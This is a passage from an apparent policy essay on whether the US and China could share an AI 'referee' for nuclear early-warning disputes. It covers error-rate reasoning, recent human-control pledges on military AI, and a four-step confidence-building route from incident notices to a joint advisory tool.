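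A better-designed institution would probably not have changed Washington's decision, because the administration had other reasons for war and troops already in place. But the inspections did matter to other governments, and France and Germany cited them when they refused to support the invasion. A referee might likewise have more influence on allies and neutral states than on the leader who least wants to hear its findings.

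When a government's staff dispute an unwelcome finding, they will often be able to say, fairly, that they have evidence the referee lacks, since it receives only the files that members agree to send. The government's analysts could test this objection by assessing the shared files alone, without their secret sources. If they then reached the same finding as the referee, the secret evidence would explain the dispute, and their leader could ask how good that evidence was. If they still reached a different finding, they would be judging the same facts differently, and somebody should find out why. This test would take hours at least, so it is better suited to working out who jammed a satellite than whether a missile is coming.

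When a question must be answered faster, a leader would need to know in advance how far to trust each side. Suppose the referee is wrong in 2% of cases and the national staff in 10%, their errors are independent, and each can answer only yes or no. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 116 times, and the referee will be right in 98 of them, or 84%. A leader who always backed the staff in these disagreements would be wrong in most of them. But the calculation needs error rates measured on comparable cases, and nobody has such rates for real attacks. A leader may also reasonably follow the less reliable source if it is the one reporting an attack, because missing a real attack and believing a false alarm have very different consequences.

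A president who stood down on the advice of a machine part-owned by the enemy, and then lost a city, would have no political defence. But a neutral proposal can also make it politically easier for a leader to back down. Recalling bombers at the suggestion of a joint body is easier than recalling them at a rival's demand, which is one reason governments use mediators.

### What governments have promised so far

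Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but none comes close to a shared system. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, from the 2025–26 session, dealt with the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly adopted it by recorded vote rather than by consensus, and like other Assembly resolutions of its kind, it is a recommendation.

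Meanwhile, older arms control arrangements were weakening. The expired New START treaty, which had limited deployed American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has no agreed successor that includes China, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes. Beijing had long resisted three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

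The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under the current US administration in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, they agreed to continue the dialogue, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

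Lonergan points out that the AI agreements contain no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a rival easier to understand, rather than as arms control. Details are also scarce, and an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

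Military communication between the United States and China has a discouraging history. Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, but the American side gave no details of any specific agreement. A government willing to suspend a hotline because of a visit might also stop sending files to a referee for a similar reason.

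### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only the launch of a "major military operation", which would exclude most of what armed forces do.

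VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is a more general aim. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is broader than the 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear use, but the 2024 promise at least exists in writing.

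Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which Beijing opposed. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News.

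The most important result for nuclear risk came from a separate meeting with President Putin, the first between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces that sentence to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a US–Soviet statement of 1985. The leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no deadline or format. WFTV quotes Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the statement "far from meaningful arms control" but a reasonable first step toward stability.

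That judgement seems fair. China's agreement to discuss nuclear risks with both rivals is new, and a referee would need at least that level of agreement. But none of these statements mentions a shared AI system. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, which is the closest thing to joint work on such a system.

### Ban, limit or build confidence first

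One position is to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. Its supporters can argue that people would rely on AI too much, that there have been too few crises for a model to learn from, and that a short rule is easier to remember under stress. A complete ban would also exclude a referee, since a machine used to tell a president whether an attack is real is part of the decision even if it is not connected to weapons. But outsiders could hardly check such a ban, and armed forces already use software to sort sensor data. An ordinary program that matched launches to notices could still be allowed under the ban, and it would do much of the referee's most useful work.

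Others would allow AI in limited supporting roles as long as people make the decisions. A referee fits this view, as do both of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen pledge. But this view defines human control so narrowly that officers could satisfy it by approving every finding within ten seconds. Governments could make the definition more demanding by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a machine's report of an attack, and by recording how often officers disagree with the machine.

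A more cautious group would begin with confidence-building measures. Lonergan thinks their Cold War record can help in judging their prospects for AI. Such measures require little of either side and don't change the balance of power, so rivals can agree on them while competing hard. China has its own interest in them, since it warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, which leaves few alternatives. But confidence-building measures tend to work less well when relations are bad, as with the suspended hotline and the Moscow warning centre that never opened.

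Starting with confidence-building looks like the best of these choices, mainly because governments wouldn't have to decide between the other two first. Incident notices would be useful whether governments later banned AI from nuclear decisions or shared a referee.

### A route in four steps

No government has proposed a route from today's incident channel to a referee. The one below is an illustration.

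| Step | What success would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI incidents | Officials answer, even when relations are bad | Whether the rival believes them |
| Joint tests on a public model | Experts can agree on the right answers | Whether governments would share secret data |
| A silent trial on real launches | How often the referee errs on launches | How it would judge a real attack |
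| A shared advisory tool for launches | Officers use good findings and catch bad ones | What a leader would do in a crisis |

The incident channel already has an obvious use. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the AFP report, asks how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A notice could include the time, the systems affected, whether the agents were still active and whom to call. The two sides should agree on a list of incidents that always require a notice, or each will report only what suits it. The real test would be whether a government sent a notice that embarrassed it while the two sides were barely speaking, since prompt replies in a quiet year would prove little.

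In the joint tests, experts from both sides would write matched cases for a small public model and compare the results, without exchanging any secrets. The model's score would matter less than whether the experts could agree on the right answers. If they couldn't agree about an invented aircraft over an invented border, they would be unlikely to agree about a real submarine, and the tests would have shown with little effort that the project should stop.

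For the silent trial, the states would build a referee that only matches launches to notices, and run it on their real missile tests and space launches without showing the findings to anyone on duty. Engineers would compare the findings with what had happened. Showing an error rate below 1% would take 300 cases without an error, or five years at 60 suitable missile tests a year, though including space launches would shorten that. The trial would also show whether each state sent its files on time, including in weeks when relations were tense.

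Duty officers would receive the findings only at the last step, and at first only findings about launches. Organisers could include wrong findings in exercises and count how many of them the officers accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. Leaders should take part too, and a new president should take part within the first few months in office. States that also adopted CATALINK, the proposed leaders' hotline, could use the exercises to practise talking to each other after a finding arrived. Proposals for de-escalation would need to be tested separately first.

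Progress might well stop early. If each step had a 60% chance of succeeding once the one before it had, the chance of reaching a shared advisory tool would be about 13%. Governments should therefore prefer steps that are useful on their own. An incident notice could prevent a mistaken retaliation next year even if nobody ever built a referee, and a common set of test cases would help each country check the AI it is already putting into its forces.
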